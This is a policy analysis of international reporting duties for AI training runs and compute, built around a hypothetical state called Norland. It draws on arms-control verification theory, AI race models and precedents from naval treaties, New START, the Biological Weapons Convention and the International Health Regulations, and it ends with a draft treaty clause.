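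The larger difference is how much a government can lose by reporting honestly. WTO rules cap an offsetting duty at the amount of the subsidy, so at worst the subsidised company normally loses its advantage in one market. If a rival used Norland's AI declaration to steal a model or disable a data centre, no rule would cap the loss. A reporting duty for AI has to work for governments that fear such theft or sabotage.

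### When inspections reveal too much

Political scientists have studied that fear mainly in arms control. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to arm less, even though both could save money. They argue that the inspections needed to rule out secret cheating often reveal too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. Without it, a state that wanted a deal could calm its rival's fear of cheating by allowing inspections.

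In their model, one state could arm and another wants to stop it. Arming costs the first state k in each period and succeeds with probability λ. The second state detects an attempt with probability τ. If it does, or if the attempt succeeds and everyone can see the result, the deal collapses. Let S be what the two states together save by keeping the deal, and G what the first state would gain from its new weapons compared with what it gets after a collapse. Leaving out a discount for future payoffs, the first state can be kept from cheating if

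(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Cheating doesn't pay if the chance that it ends the deal, multiplied by the most the cheat could lose (S), is at least the expected gain minus the cost of the attempt (k). The deal ends if the attempt either succeeds or is detected. Suppose S is 15, the gain from success (G) is 60 and k is 1. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, monitors need to detect 26 per cent of attempts to deter cheating. If the chance is 20 per cent, they need to detect 67 per cent. A state therefore has to watch its rival more closely when the rival can build a capability quickly.

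Opening up raises τ, but it may also improve the other side's prospects in a war. If it improves them enough, the other side will do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions. If openness had no military side effect, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because a state could open up until detection was close to certain.

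Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstructed visits were to sites connected with Saddam Hussein's safety, such as his palaces and the security office that both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded him. He had reason to fear inspections, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

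Narrower inspections can reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that American and Soviet inspectors be allowed to visit any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth technology. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles succeeded with less extensive inspections. The United States proposed inspections at a single production facility, using a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

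In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues treat the same trade-off as the central political challenge for some AI agreements. They note that states can observe the broad shape of each other's chip and power infrastructure without help, but can't reliably learn in detail what the computers are doing. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a duty to declare chip stocks might require little openness, while a duty to report training runs would require much more.

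Coe and Vaynman study agreements that limit weapons, whereas a reporting duty sets no limits. Norland might gain less by breaking such a duty (a smaller G), so looser monitoring could be enough. But two rivals that both keep building also save less by keeping the agreement (a smaller S), which makes cheating harder to deter. The net effect could go either way. *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* (2018) offers a precedent for valuing information in its own right. It argues that success in arms control once depended almost entirely on limits to states' arsenals, but increasingly depends on the access to information that states gain.

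### Civil and military uses that look alike

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, tried to explain why states manage to control some technologies with both civil and military uses but not others. They compared 24 kinds of armament technology on two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civil use, which affects how closely inspectors must look. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see.

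| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited access |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", where inspectors would have to look so closely that they would see too much.

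Military AI capabilities seem hard to verify because the chips that run a shopping assistant can also plan air strikes, and both armies and supermarkets use them. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* contrasts military AI with the missiles covered by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 shared a first stage, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Inspectors can't take a comparable measurement of a model's parameters to show whether it might escalate a war.

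But a reporting rule can cover military and civil AI alike. If Norland must declare every large training run, an inspector only needs to establish that a run is large. That moves the task out of the bottom row of the table, but it stays in the right-hand column because the chips are still housed among company secrets and, at the defence site, military ones. A rule limited to *military* AI programmes would have both problems, since inspectors would also have to tell military runs from civil ones.

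The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, raises the more basic objection that the American and Chinese governments have both wrongly treated AI as a class of weapons that one can count and cap. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over inputs such as computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good argument against counting "AI weapons" but a weaker one against declaring compute, since chips can be counted and are among the inputs the institute lists. It does show that a chip declaration would give rivals information about Norland's overall industrial strength, which Norland may be as reluctant to share as any military secret.

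### When knowing a rival's progress makes a race more dangerous

The risks of disclosure discussed so far are to the state that discloses. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) raises the possibility that disclosure makes everyone less safe.

In the model, teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score always wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its chosen safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

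Suppose there are two teams, e is 1, μ is 2, and the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.4. If each team knows only its own capability, in equilibrium it sets safety at half that figure. The stronger team chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25 per cent risk of disaster. Now suppose both teams know both capabilities. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 1.0, and its rival could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. The rival would prefer a nearly 40 per cent chance of success to the zero it gets by losing. The leader foresees this and cuts its safety to 0.1, where the rival couldn't win even with no safety at all. The risk of disaster is then 90 per cent.

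If the second team's capability is only 0.3, the same information makes the race safer. The leader can choose full safety, score 0.5 and still win, so the risk falls from 25 per cent to zero. Disclosure calms a race between unequal rivals and inflames one between close rivals. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
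|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the race is safest when no competitor knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. Sharing figures is more dangerous than keeping them secret in the left column, where rivals are bitter and capabilities vary widely, but safer in the right column, where there is less enmity and more to gain from cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues drew attention to the danger of information, but their own formulas contain exceptions.

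Two of their assumptions are extreme. The team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed both. They let luck play a part in the race. If the scores of two states are a and b, the chance that the first wins is

exp(m × a) / (exp(m × a) + exp(m × b))

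Here m is the race's *decisiveness*. A lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 60 per cent chance of winning when m = 4 and an 88 per cent chance when m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches certainty, as in the older model.

This assumption reverses the result over much of the range. Their equations imply that two states that know they are equally capable will choose a safety level of 2/(m × e), or full safety if that exceeds 1. At full enmity they run a 90 per cent risk of disaster when m is 20, a 50 per cent risk when m is 4, and none when m is 2 or less. In a race that depends heavily on luck, even close rivals gain little by cutting corners. States that know their capabilities are far apart compete less anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information is safer than private information except when the race is highly decisive. Dropping the other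 assumption doesn't restore the case for secrecy, because the more the loser's carelessness matters, the more dangerous the race becomes, whatever the states know about each other.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a technology race to be highly decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, because everyone then knows how resources turn into success. If larger training runs reliably produce better models, AI fits that description, and a declaration showing that two rivals are level would be risky. If progress depends more on unpredictable new ideas, disclosure looks better. Reasonable people disagree about the balance between scale and new ideas, and it may change from year to year.

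History offers some support for openness. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped drive the American one, and Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that people may not behave as calmly as the laggard in these models. If falling behind affects governments in the same way, telling Norland's rival how far behind it is could make it more reckless.

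Disclosure also matters if both rivals would like to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing AI firms. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm in the model prefers to stop, but only if its rivals stop too. If the firms can't monitor one another well, they end up in a war of attrition. This supports reporting training runs promptly, since a report that arrives a year late is no help in checking whether a rival has stopped.

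### Doubt as a deterrent

A state may also want its rivals to remain unsure. In 2008 the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström modelled a weak state that can refuse inspections, leaving a stronger one guessing whether it has dangerous weapons. This doubt can deter an attack and so reduce the weak state's need to acquire the weapons.

Suppose Norland's neighbour would gain 10 by attacking if Norland had no AI system able to shut down the neighbour's grid, and would lose 40 if Norland had one. The neighbour will attack only if it thinks the chance that Norland has such a system is below 20 per cent. If it puts the chance at 30 per cent, it will not attack, even if Norland has no such system. An honest declaration that there is no system would remove that protection and give Norland a reason to build one.

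Saddam Hussein is the usual example of a ruler who kept his enemies guessing, and many accounts of the Iraq war say that he did so to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman think those accounts misread him, and that he was mainly protecting himself from a coup. If they are right, the most famous case of deterrence by doubt is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Deterrence by doubt is in any case a stronger objection to reporting what AI systems can do than to reporting chips, since a neighbour that knows about Norland's 30,000 chips still has to guess what the ministry has built with them. (The ministry may not fully know either.)

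### Why the leader may refuse

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies these ideas to a concrete agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips, and allow the run to be monitored. Each would get warning of the other's large runs without having to limit its own progress. Daley considers this weaker than a cap but still useful, because it makes surprise less damaging.

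Daley says the bargain makes sense only if both sides expect development to continue and neither believes that a small, temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly. An emergency effort to catch up after a surprise must also cost more than concealment is worth. If a large enough lead in AI would instead give its owner a durable and decisive advantage, warning the other side weakens that advantage. The leader then has no reason to join the agreement, though the laggard may welcome it.

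Suppose Norland is ahead of its rival and plans a 100-day training run that would extend its lead. If it keeps the run secret, the rival finds out in June, when the model appears. If Norland declares the run in February, the rival has four more months to buy chips, poach researchers or start a run of its own. Norland would get warning of the rival's runs in return, but it expects those runs to be less worrying because it is ahead, so the exchange favours the rival.

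Exchanging disclosures is more attractive to both countries when neither knows who is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that choose between a complete pause and a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A frontrunner that is sure of its lead may race, but uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible can leave neither country able to count on winning. This suggests that governments should agree to declare their training runs before the declarations reveal which of them is winning. Once Norland knows it has a large lead, it has less reason to keep reporting.

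Governments that accept inspection in principle may still fail to agree on the details. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs couldn't always distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but they also created chances to spy. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection. An AI treaty could similarly cover companies' sites but leave out those run by ministries.

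### Rivals that did disclose

Rival powers have nevertheless told each other about their most important weapons. In the Second London Naval Treaty, signed in March 1936, Britain, France and the United States dropped earlier limits on the total size of their fleets but kept limits on individual ships, including 35,000 tons for a battleship. Each had to send the others its construction programme within the first four months of every year, and the size, speed and guns of each major ship at least four months before laying the keel. A duty to give advance notice of training runs would work in much the same way.

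The signatories lost relatively little through this openness. Coe and Vaynman argue that the interwar naval limits succeeded because spies and newspapers could follow the building of large warships, which took years and usually happened in the open. France insisted on inspections for any deal on armies and air forces, but Britain and the United States opposed them. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen, or what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". A state may want to hide weakness as well as strength, and Norland might be just as embarrassed to declare that a third of its chips were broken.

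Declarations didn't prevent deception, however. Germany agreed to exchange similar information with Britain in 1937, but described the *Bismarck* as a ship of 35,000 tons when it was nearer 42,000. Japan, the most worrying builder, had walked out of the 1936 negotiations and was outside the treaty. When the three signatories asked it in early 1938 whether it was building ships beyond their limits, it refused to answer. It was building the *Yamato*, of more than 60,000 tons, behind screens. The signatories didn't learn the ship's true size in time, although the British Admiralty had been confident in 1932 that a "large excess would be readily detected". Japan's refusal was still informative, and in June 1938 the signatories used the treaty's procedures to raise their own limit to 45,000 tons.

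New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011, went much further. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under its counting rules. Twice a year the two governments exchanged data on their missiles, bombers, launchers and bases. Between exchanges they notified each other of changes, such as a missile's move to another base, generally within five days. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, which the host had covered to hide their design. By early 2023 the two countries had exchanged about 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections.

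Disclosure under New START survived Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, so hostile powers can keep exchanging information, but it depended on both governments wanting it to continue. They paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data and notifications, though it said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The United States then withheld its own data. *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) notes that the treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026 ended the last binding transparency framework for the two countries' strategic nuclear forces. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, thinks the Cold War system of nuclear arms control may be beyond repair, and blames domestic politics that punish compromise,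 new technologies and contests among more than two parties, conditions that also apply to AI.

New START also had an advantage that an AI agreement might lack. Each country could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither lost much by revealing how many missiles it had. If anything, an arsenal deters better when its size is known. Daley similarly argues that some nuclear agreements rested partly on the acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race may offer no such basis for restraint if it could end in a lasting monopoly.

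The two governments also told each other how many missiles their submarines carried, but not where the submarines were on patrol. Norland could similarly declare its number of chips and keep its methods and models secret. The analogy holds only while a chip count is a poor guide to who is about to win. Neither Washington nor Moscow could have built enough missiles between two data exchanges to escape retaliation, but Norland could train several new models in six months.

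## Deciding which AI projects must be notified

Norland can declare its chips and keep its methods secret only if its officials know which chips and training runs to declare. The condition that determines whether a project must be notified is called its *trigger*, and drafters can choose from five kinds.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A purpose, such as "military AI" | Small projects as well as large ones | Civil projects that an army could use later | The ministry that knows the purpose |
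| A quantity of FLOP or chips | Any large run, whatever it is for | Dangerous models that need little compute | Anyone who has the chip records |
| A list of named activities | Whatever the drafters thought of | Whatever developers have invented since | Whoever updates the list |
| A set of questions | New kinds of project that look dangerous | Projects whose danger officials misjudge | The official who answers the questions |
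| A catch-all clause | In principle, everything | In practice, whatever a government prefers to hide | The government that would have to report |

Most of the evidence on how officials apply such triggers comes from biology and public health.

### Purposes and other labels

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but allows research on defending against them. Weapons work and defensive research can look the same from outside, since a laboratory studying how anthrax spreads may be designing a detector or a weapon. The convention has no inspectors. Instead, its members have exchanged annual forms known as confidence-building measures since 1987.

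On one of these forms, a state declares whether it has any "national biological defence research and development programmes". Programmes are defined by their purpose, but the form also lists the kinds of work that count, including treatment, detection, decontamination and studies of virulence. It covers programmes on the state's territory or under its control anywhere, and work by contractors. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015), a state with such a programme must describe its aims, funding and structure. It must also complete a further form for each facility that devotes "a substantial proportion of its resources" to the programme. The form gives no figure for "substantial", so a state could honestly include or leave out a university institute that does a tenth of its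 work for the army.

The guide's sample answers, adapted from a German return, lean towards disclosure. They include about €9 million of defence ministry spending in 2011, but also an interior ministry programme that spent roughly €5,000 and ran two workshops. Germany left most of its subsidies out of its WTO report, but declaring a subsidy may bring an extra duty on its exports, whereas declaring a workshop reassures its neighbours.

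Even a single government can have trouble deciding which of its systems count as AI. An executive order of December 2020 requires US federal agencies to list their own uses of AI. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, checked the lists for 2022. Of 23 agencies outside defence, three reported no uses and the other 20 reported 1,241, of which only about 200 were in operation (Washington Technology, *Agencies have over 1,200 AI uses planned or in operation, watchdog finds*, 2023). Five agencies gave full information on every use. The other 15 lists had gaps or errors, such as missing stages of development, and two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

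In another audit, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security had listed a cybersecurity tool that lacked the characteristics of AI, according to Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024). Biometric Update's *US agencies not complying with AI laws and rules* reports that one of the auditors' main concerns was the government's lack of a common definition of AI. The US agencies had little reason to deceive anyone, and they all answered to the same president. Rival governments would probably apply a phrase like "military AI" even less consistently. The audit may also understate the problem, since it could easily miss systems that agencies left off their lists.

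The largest omission results from legal exemptions. The Department of Defense doesn't have to file a list, as GAO noted in a later report on generative AI, and the executive order also leaves out AI used in national security systems at other agencies.

### The case for a number

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies mainly on numerical thresholds. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to halt progress towards AI that far surpasses humans, so their draft agreement combines reporting with a ban. Developers could freely carry out training runs below 10^22 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and the agreement would prohibit anything larger.

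A companion text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, requires a state to send an international agency all the training code and an estimate of the FLOP before a run in the middle band starts, and to give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead, although the agency can extend the deadline. Further training of an existing model also counts as a run, but the ban on it starts at 10^23 FLOP. States must also place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost around $500,000 in 2025) in a facility they have declared to the agency.

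Sixteen H100s at 40 per cent of their top speed take 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and almost five years to perform 10^24. The owner of an undeclared cluster could therefore carry out a small run in secret, but a prohibited one would take years. At Norland's defence site, 30,000 H100s would pass 10^22 FLOP in 14 minutes. A treaty that requires only disclosure would need higher thresholds, or the ministry would have to report nearly every experiment.

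The main argument for a fixed compute threshold is that officials can apply it without agreeing about anything else. An engineer can estimate the FLOP of a planned run without knowing whether the model will guide missiles or answer customers, and two engineers with the same chip records should reach about the same answer if the treaty tells them how to count. Before spending any money, a company can also tell whether its project must be notified. If a neighbour discovers that Norland didn't report a run of 10^26 FLOP, Norland can't claim that it interpreted "large" differently.

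The usual objection is that a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. Scher and colleagues accept this, since better algorithms and data make models trained with the same compute more capable over time. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two thirds every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^24 in four years, and a threshold of 10^25 would cover the first but miss the second. That is a reason to lower the threshold over time. But cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because they allow more routine runs to cross it and overwhelm reviewers with paperwork. The right starting point is also unknown, and Scher and colleagues chose low figures partly because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

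Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, the head of the agency could change the figures immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a 15-member council approved it. That is fast, but few defence ministries would give a foreign official such power over what they must report. A scheduled vote on the figures would be slower but easier to accept. An outdated number still seems a smaller problem than a vague word, because everyone can see the number and propose another.

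### Lists, questions and a catch-all

The International Health Regulations, which have bound nearly every country since 2007, combine the other three triggers. Annex 2 lists four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, of which a government must report even a single case. For a second group, including cholera and Ebola, officials must work through a set of questions to decide whether to report. A catch-all applies the same questions to any other event of potential international concern, "including those of unknown causes or sources", in the wording of the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024).

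There are four questions, set out in WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO). Otherwise it waits and reassesses when it learns more. A government has up to 48 hours to complete the assessment and then 24 hours to notify WHO, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations*. Officials who lack the information to answer can consult WHO. In 2024, governments adopted amendments that changed the wording from a state "may" consult to it "should" consult.

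In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested whether officials agree when they use Annex 2. They invited the responsible offices in 193 countries to judge ten invented events, and 142 replied between November 2009 and January 2010. For each event, the officials answered the four questions and decided whether a country would have to notify it. Seven experts judged the same events separately, and an answer counted as the standard if at least five of them gave it.

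Across the ten events, the typical majority among officials was 78 per cent. On six events, between 76 and 91 per cent thought that the country had to notify. Officials were almost evenly divided on the other four, with a typical majority of 55 per cent, so two officials picked at random would have agreed about half the time. Officials usually recognised the events that the experts considered notifiable, but the typical official also wanted to notify two of the four that the experts would have left out.

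Officials largely agreed when the answer was obvious, such as whether heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water is serious. They disagreed about whether a moderate rise in dengue fever was serious, and Haustein and colleagues thought only a numerical threshold would produce complete agreement on that. The question about international spread caused the most trouble. Sixty-four per cent of officials broke the two-out-of-four rule at least once, and officials as a group notified less often than their own answers required.

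Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tested Annex 2 on 175 real events. An investigator applied the rule using only what people knew at the time, and three experts judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The rule would have required reports of 44 of the 46 events that the experts judged to be of concern and 80 of the other 129, so nearly two thirds of all reports would have been false alarms.

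False alarms do little harm in public health as long as reports are few, and missing an epidemic is far worse. They would do more harm in AI, because each unnecessary report could reveal something about a defence project to a rival. Norland's officials would therefore be tempted to answer "no" whenever a question was open to interpretation. The questions are also hard to answer before a training run, when even the developer may not know what the model will be able to do. They are more useful once there is a model to test.

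Clear criteria can't make a government want to report. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 13 per cent of the officials had never notified WHO of a potential emergency. Most of the rest relied mainly on the criteria in Annex 2 of the Regulations when they notified. Only 5 per cent admitted to deciding against notifying a potential emergency, and one reason given was "maybe fear of its impact". The true share may well be higher, because few officials would volunteer this.

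Lists also become outdated, though drafters can slow this down. The biological weapons forms used to ask about laboratories that met very high safety standards, "for example" those at biosafety level 4, the highest. The European Union's *Enhancement of the Confidence-Building Measure (CBM) Process* (2006) argued that the wording had to be unequivocal. Since 2011 the form has referred to the latest edition of WHO's laboratory manual or equivalent guidelines, so the definition changes when specialists revise the manual. A list of AI activities could similarly refer to a technical annex that experts update.

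It is hard to prove that a silent state has broken a catch-all clause, because the state can always say that it saw no danger. But the clause does give a worried official the authority to report something the drafters never imagined.

### Notice before a run and a report after it

Advance notice gives other states time to ask questions, prepare or, under the institute's draft, withhold permission. But it is only a forecast, and Norland's company may plan a run of 10^26 FLOP, then stop a quarter of the way through because the results are disappointing. A report after the run can give the actual dates and FLOP, which other states can compare with the forecast, but by then the model exists.

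A rule that requires only advance notice can miss a training run that grows past the threshold after it starts. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a developer could plan a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then extend it because the model is still improving. It would not have had to notify anyone at the start, and the rule would not require it to do so later. The rule therefore needs a second deadline, counted from when a run crosses the threshold. A rule that requires only a final report is easier to evade, because a developer that keeps updating its model can say that the run hasn't finished. Requiring an interim report every six months would prevent that.

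### Why a state with nothing to report should still file

If Norland sends nothing, its neighbours can't tell whether it has no notifiable projects, has forgotten the deadline or is hiding something. A *nil return*, a signed statement that there is nothing to report, shows that it hasn't forgotten. Requiring one also makes hiding a project riskier, since Norland would have to sign a false statement rather than stay quiet.

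The biological weapons forms require a "null report" from a state without a defence programme. But according to the European Union's paper, only 33 to 46 of the 155 members filed in any year between 2000 and 2005, and more than 90 filed nothing in the whole period. Of the 82 non-aligned and other states that filed nothing in those years, 27 had filed before. The paper suggests that some may have thought one return was enough if they had nothing more to report.

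Even the declarations that states did file were hard to understand. The cover page let states tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare". Some ticked the first but filled in the form anyway, and some ticked both. The European Union proposed four options instead: something to declare for the first time, a change to an earlier declaration, no change since a stated year, and nothing to declare at all. The cover page in the UN's 2015 guide asks for the year of the last declaration, but still has the two boxes that caused the confusion.

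Participation has since improved a great deal. Daniel Feakes, who heads the convention's small support office, told members that a record 113 states filed in 2024 and that the number that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025 (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). The convention now has 189 members, so about four in ten still don't file in a given year.

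Few people seem to read the results. The office polled about 60 officials responsible for the forms, and only 7 per cent said they regularly looked at other countries' returns, while 29 per cent said they never did. In 2025, 65 per cent of the returns were open only to other governments. Shearer, Potter and colleagues write in *BWC confidence-building measures* that the problems include restricted access, a lack of analysis, low participation and doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate. Feakes warned that the forms were never designed to assess whether states comply with the convention.

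A return can be useful to the government that writes it even if nobody else reads it. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) points out that gathering the information makes ministries talk to each other and lets a government check that it knows what is happening under its own jurisdiction. Before Norland's foreign ministry could sign a nil return on AI, someone would have to ask the defence ministry, the intelligence service and the company what they were training, which some governments have probably never done.

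### Four hard cases in Norland

Suppose Norland has joined a treaty with a notification threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and its defence ministry downloads a public model that a foreign company trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The ministry trains it further on secret intercepts, using 5 × 10^22 FLOP. The adapted model is plainly military AI, but only the ministry knows that it exists. The further training uses a two-hundredth of the treaty's threshold, though it would be reportable under the institute's much lower one. Counting the foreign company's FLOP as well wouldn't bring this model over the threshold, and with a larger public model it would make every student project that adapted the model notifiable. A list of notifiable activities can cover the ministry's project if it includes, for example, adapting a model of any size to attack computer networks. The project would still be hard to detect, because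 the ministry needs only 1,000 chips for about 35 hours.

In the second case, the ministry trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and hands it to the intelligence service, which trains it with another 6 × 10^24. Each agency stays below the threshold, although the model's total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds it. The rule should therefore count all the FLOP used to train a model, no matter who performs them. The institute's draft similarly forbids states to break up a hardware cluster to escape the definition. To count FLOP by model, Norland needs one office with clearance to see both agencies' records.

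Either Norland or the host country could report the 20,000 chips that Norland rents abroad. The biological weapons forms cover work under a state's "jurisdiction or control anywhere", which would plausibly make Norland responsible for what it does on those chips, but the host country can count the chips more easily. The simplest division is for the host to declare the chips and Norland to notify the runs, with both using the same reference number for the site so that nobody counts the chips twice.

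Finally, the company trains a commercial model with 10^26 FLOP, and a year later the army buys it. If the treaty covers private work, Norland has already notified the run, and the purchase adds no FLOP. If the treaty covers only state programmes, Norland reports nothing, because the run was private at the time. A purpose trigger might apply from the day of the purchase, but the army could avoid it by describing the model as office software. It would be better for the treaty to require states to report their armies' use of such models. A line in the annual declaration is enough, since most armies will soon use large models for routine work.

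### A model clause

The following clause sets numerical thresholds for training runs and facilities, lists a few military uses, and includes a catch-all that triggers a consultation. The figures are starting points for negotiators. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need more than nine months to perform 10^25 FLOP, so a developer would struggle to complete a notifiable run quickly at a single undeclared site. If the parties can't agree on new figures, the old ones fall by half, which gives governments that want fewer reports a reason to negotiate.

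The clause also avoids the word "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that in August 2026, members of the Biological Weapons Convention found this ambiguity in the English version of an earlier request for information. The other five language versions could only mean every two years, according to the same report.

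1. Each party shall notify the Secretariat at least 30 days before the start of any training run that it expects to exceed 10^25 FLOP. If a run exceeds that figure unexpectedly, the party shall notify the Secretariat within five days.
2. Within 30 days of the end of a notifiable run, and every six months while it continues, the party shall report its dates, its location and the FLOP performed.
3. These duties apply to runs by the party's own agencies and by any person or company under its jurisdiction, including runs on chips that they rent abroad. Each party shall declare every facility on its territory that has more than 1,000 H100-equivalents.
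4. All FLOP that contribute to the same model count as one run, whoever performs them and wherever. This does not include FLOP that an unconnected developer performed before releasing the model to the public.
5. In its annual declaration, each party shall list every model above the figure in paragraph 1 that its armed forces or intelligence services use, including models they have bought. It shall also list every model, of any size, that they have trained or adapted to attack computer networks or select military targets.
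6. If a party doubts whether it must notify a project, or knows of any other AI project under its jurisdiction that could cause serious harm in another state, it shall consult the Secretariat. The Secretariat shall answer in writing within 15 days. If it does not, the party shall notify the project.
7. By 31 January each year, each party shall state, separately for its runs, its facilities and its military uses, whether it has something to declare for the first time, a change to declare, no change since a stated year, or nothing to declare. A minister shall sign the statement.
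8. A party may withhold technical details to protect its essential security interests. It may not withhold the existence, dates or size of a notifiable run.
9. The parties shall vote on the figures in paragraphs 1 and 3 once every 24 months. If they do not agree to keep or replace a figure, it falls by half.

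## Counting and reporting compute and training runs

The model clause requires Norland to declare the size of each notifiable training run and every facility with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents. Norland's January declaration must also cover how it used the chips during the rest of the year. The official who fills in the compute section needs to keep three quantities separate: how many chips Norland has, how many hours it used them for each purpose, and how many FLOP it used to train each model.

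### Chips, chip-hours and FLOP

Officials count chips on a particular day. A chip-hour is one chip for one hour, so a run on 30,000 chips for 90 days takes 64.8 million chip-hours. Norland's form for last year might look like this, with chips in H100-equivalents and chip-hours in millions:

| | Company site | Defence site | Rented abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on 31 December | 150,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
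| Chip-hours available in the year | 1,314 | 263 | 175 | 1,752 |
| Training and research | 600 | 125 | 100 | 825 |
| Running finished models | 451 | 98 | 60 | 609 |
| Idle or broken | 263 | 40 | 15 | 318 |
| Runs above the threshold | listed singly, in FLOP | listed singly, in FLOP | listed singly, in FLOP | |

A neighbour can tell from the number of chips what Norland could do, but not what it did. If Norland also reports chip-hours, the neighbour learns that the ministry used 125 million chip-hours on training and research, which might mean two large runs or ten thousand small experiments. The list of runs would show which, but on its own it would leave out everything below the threshold.

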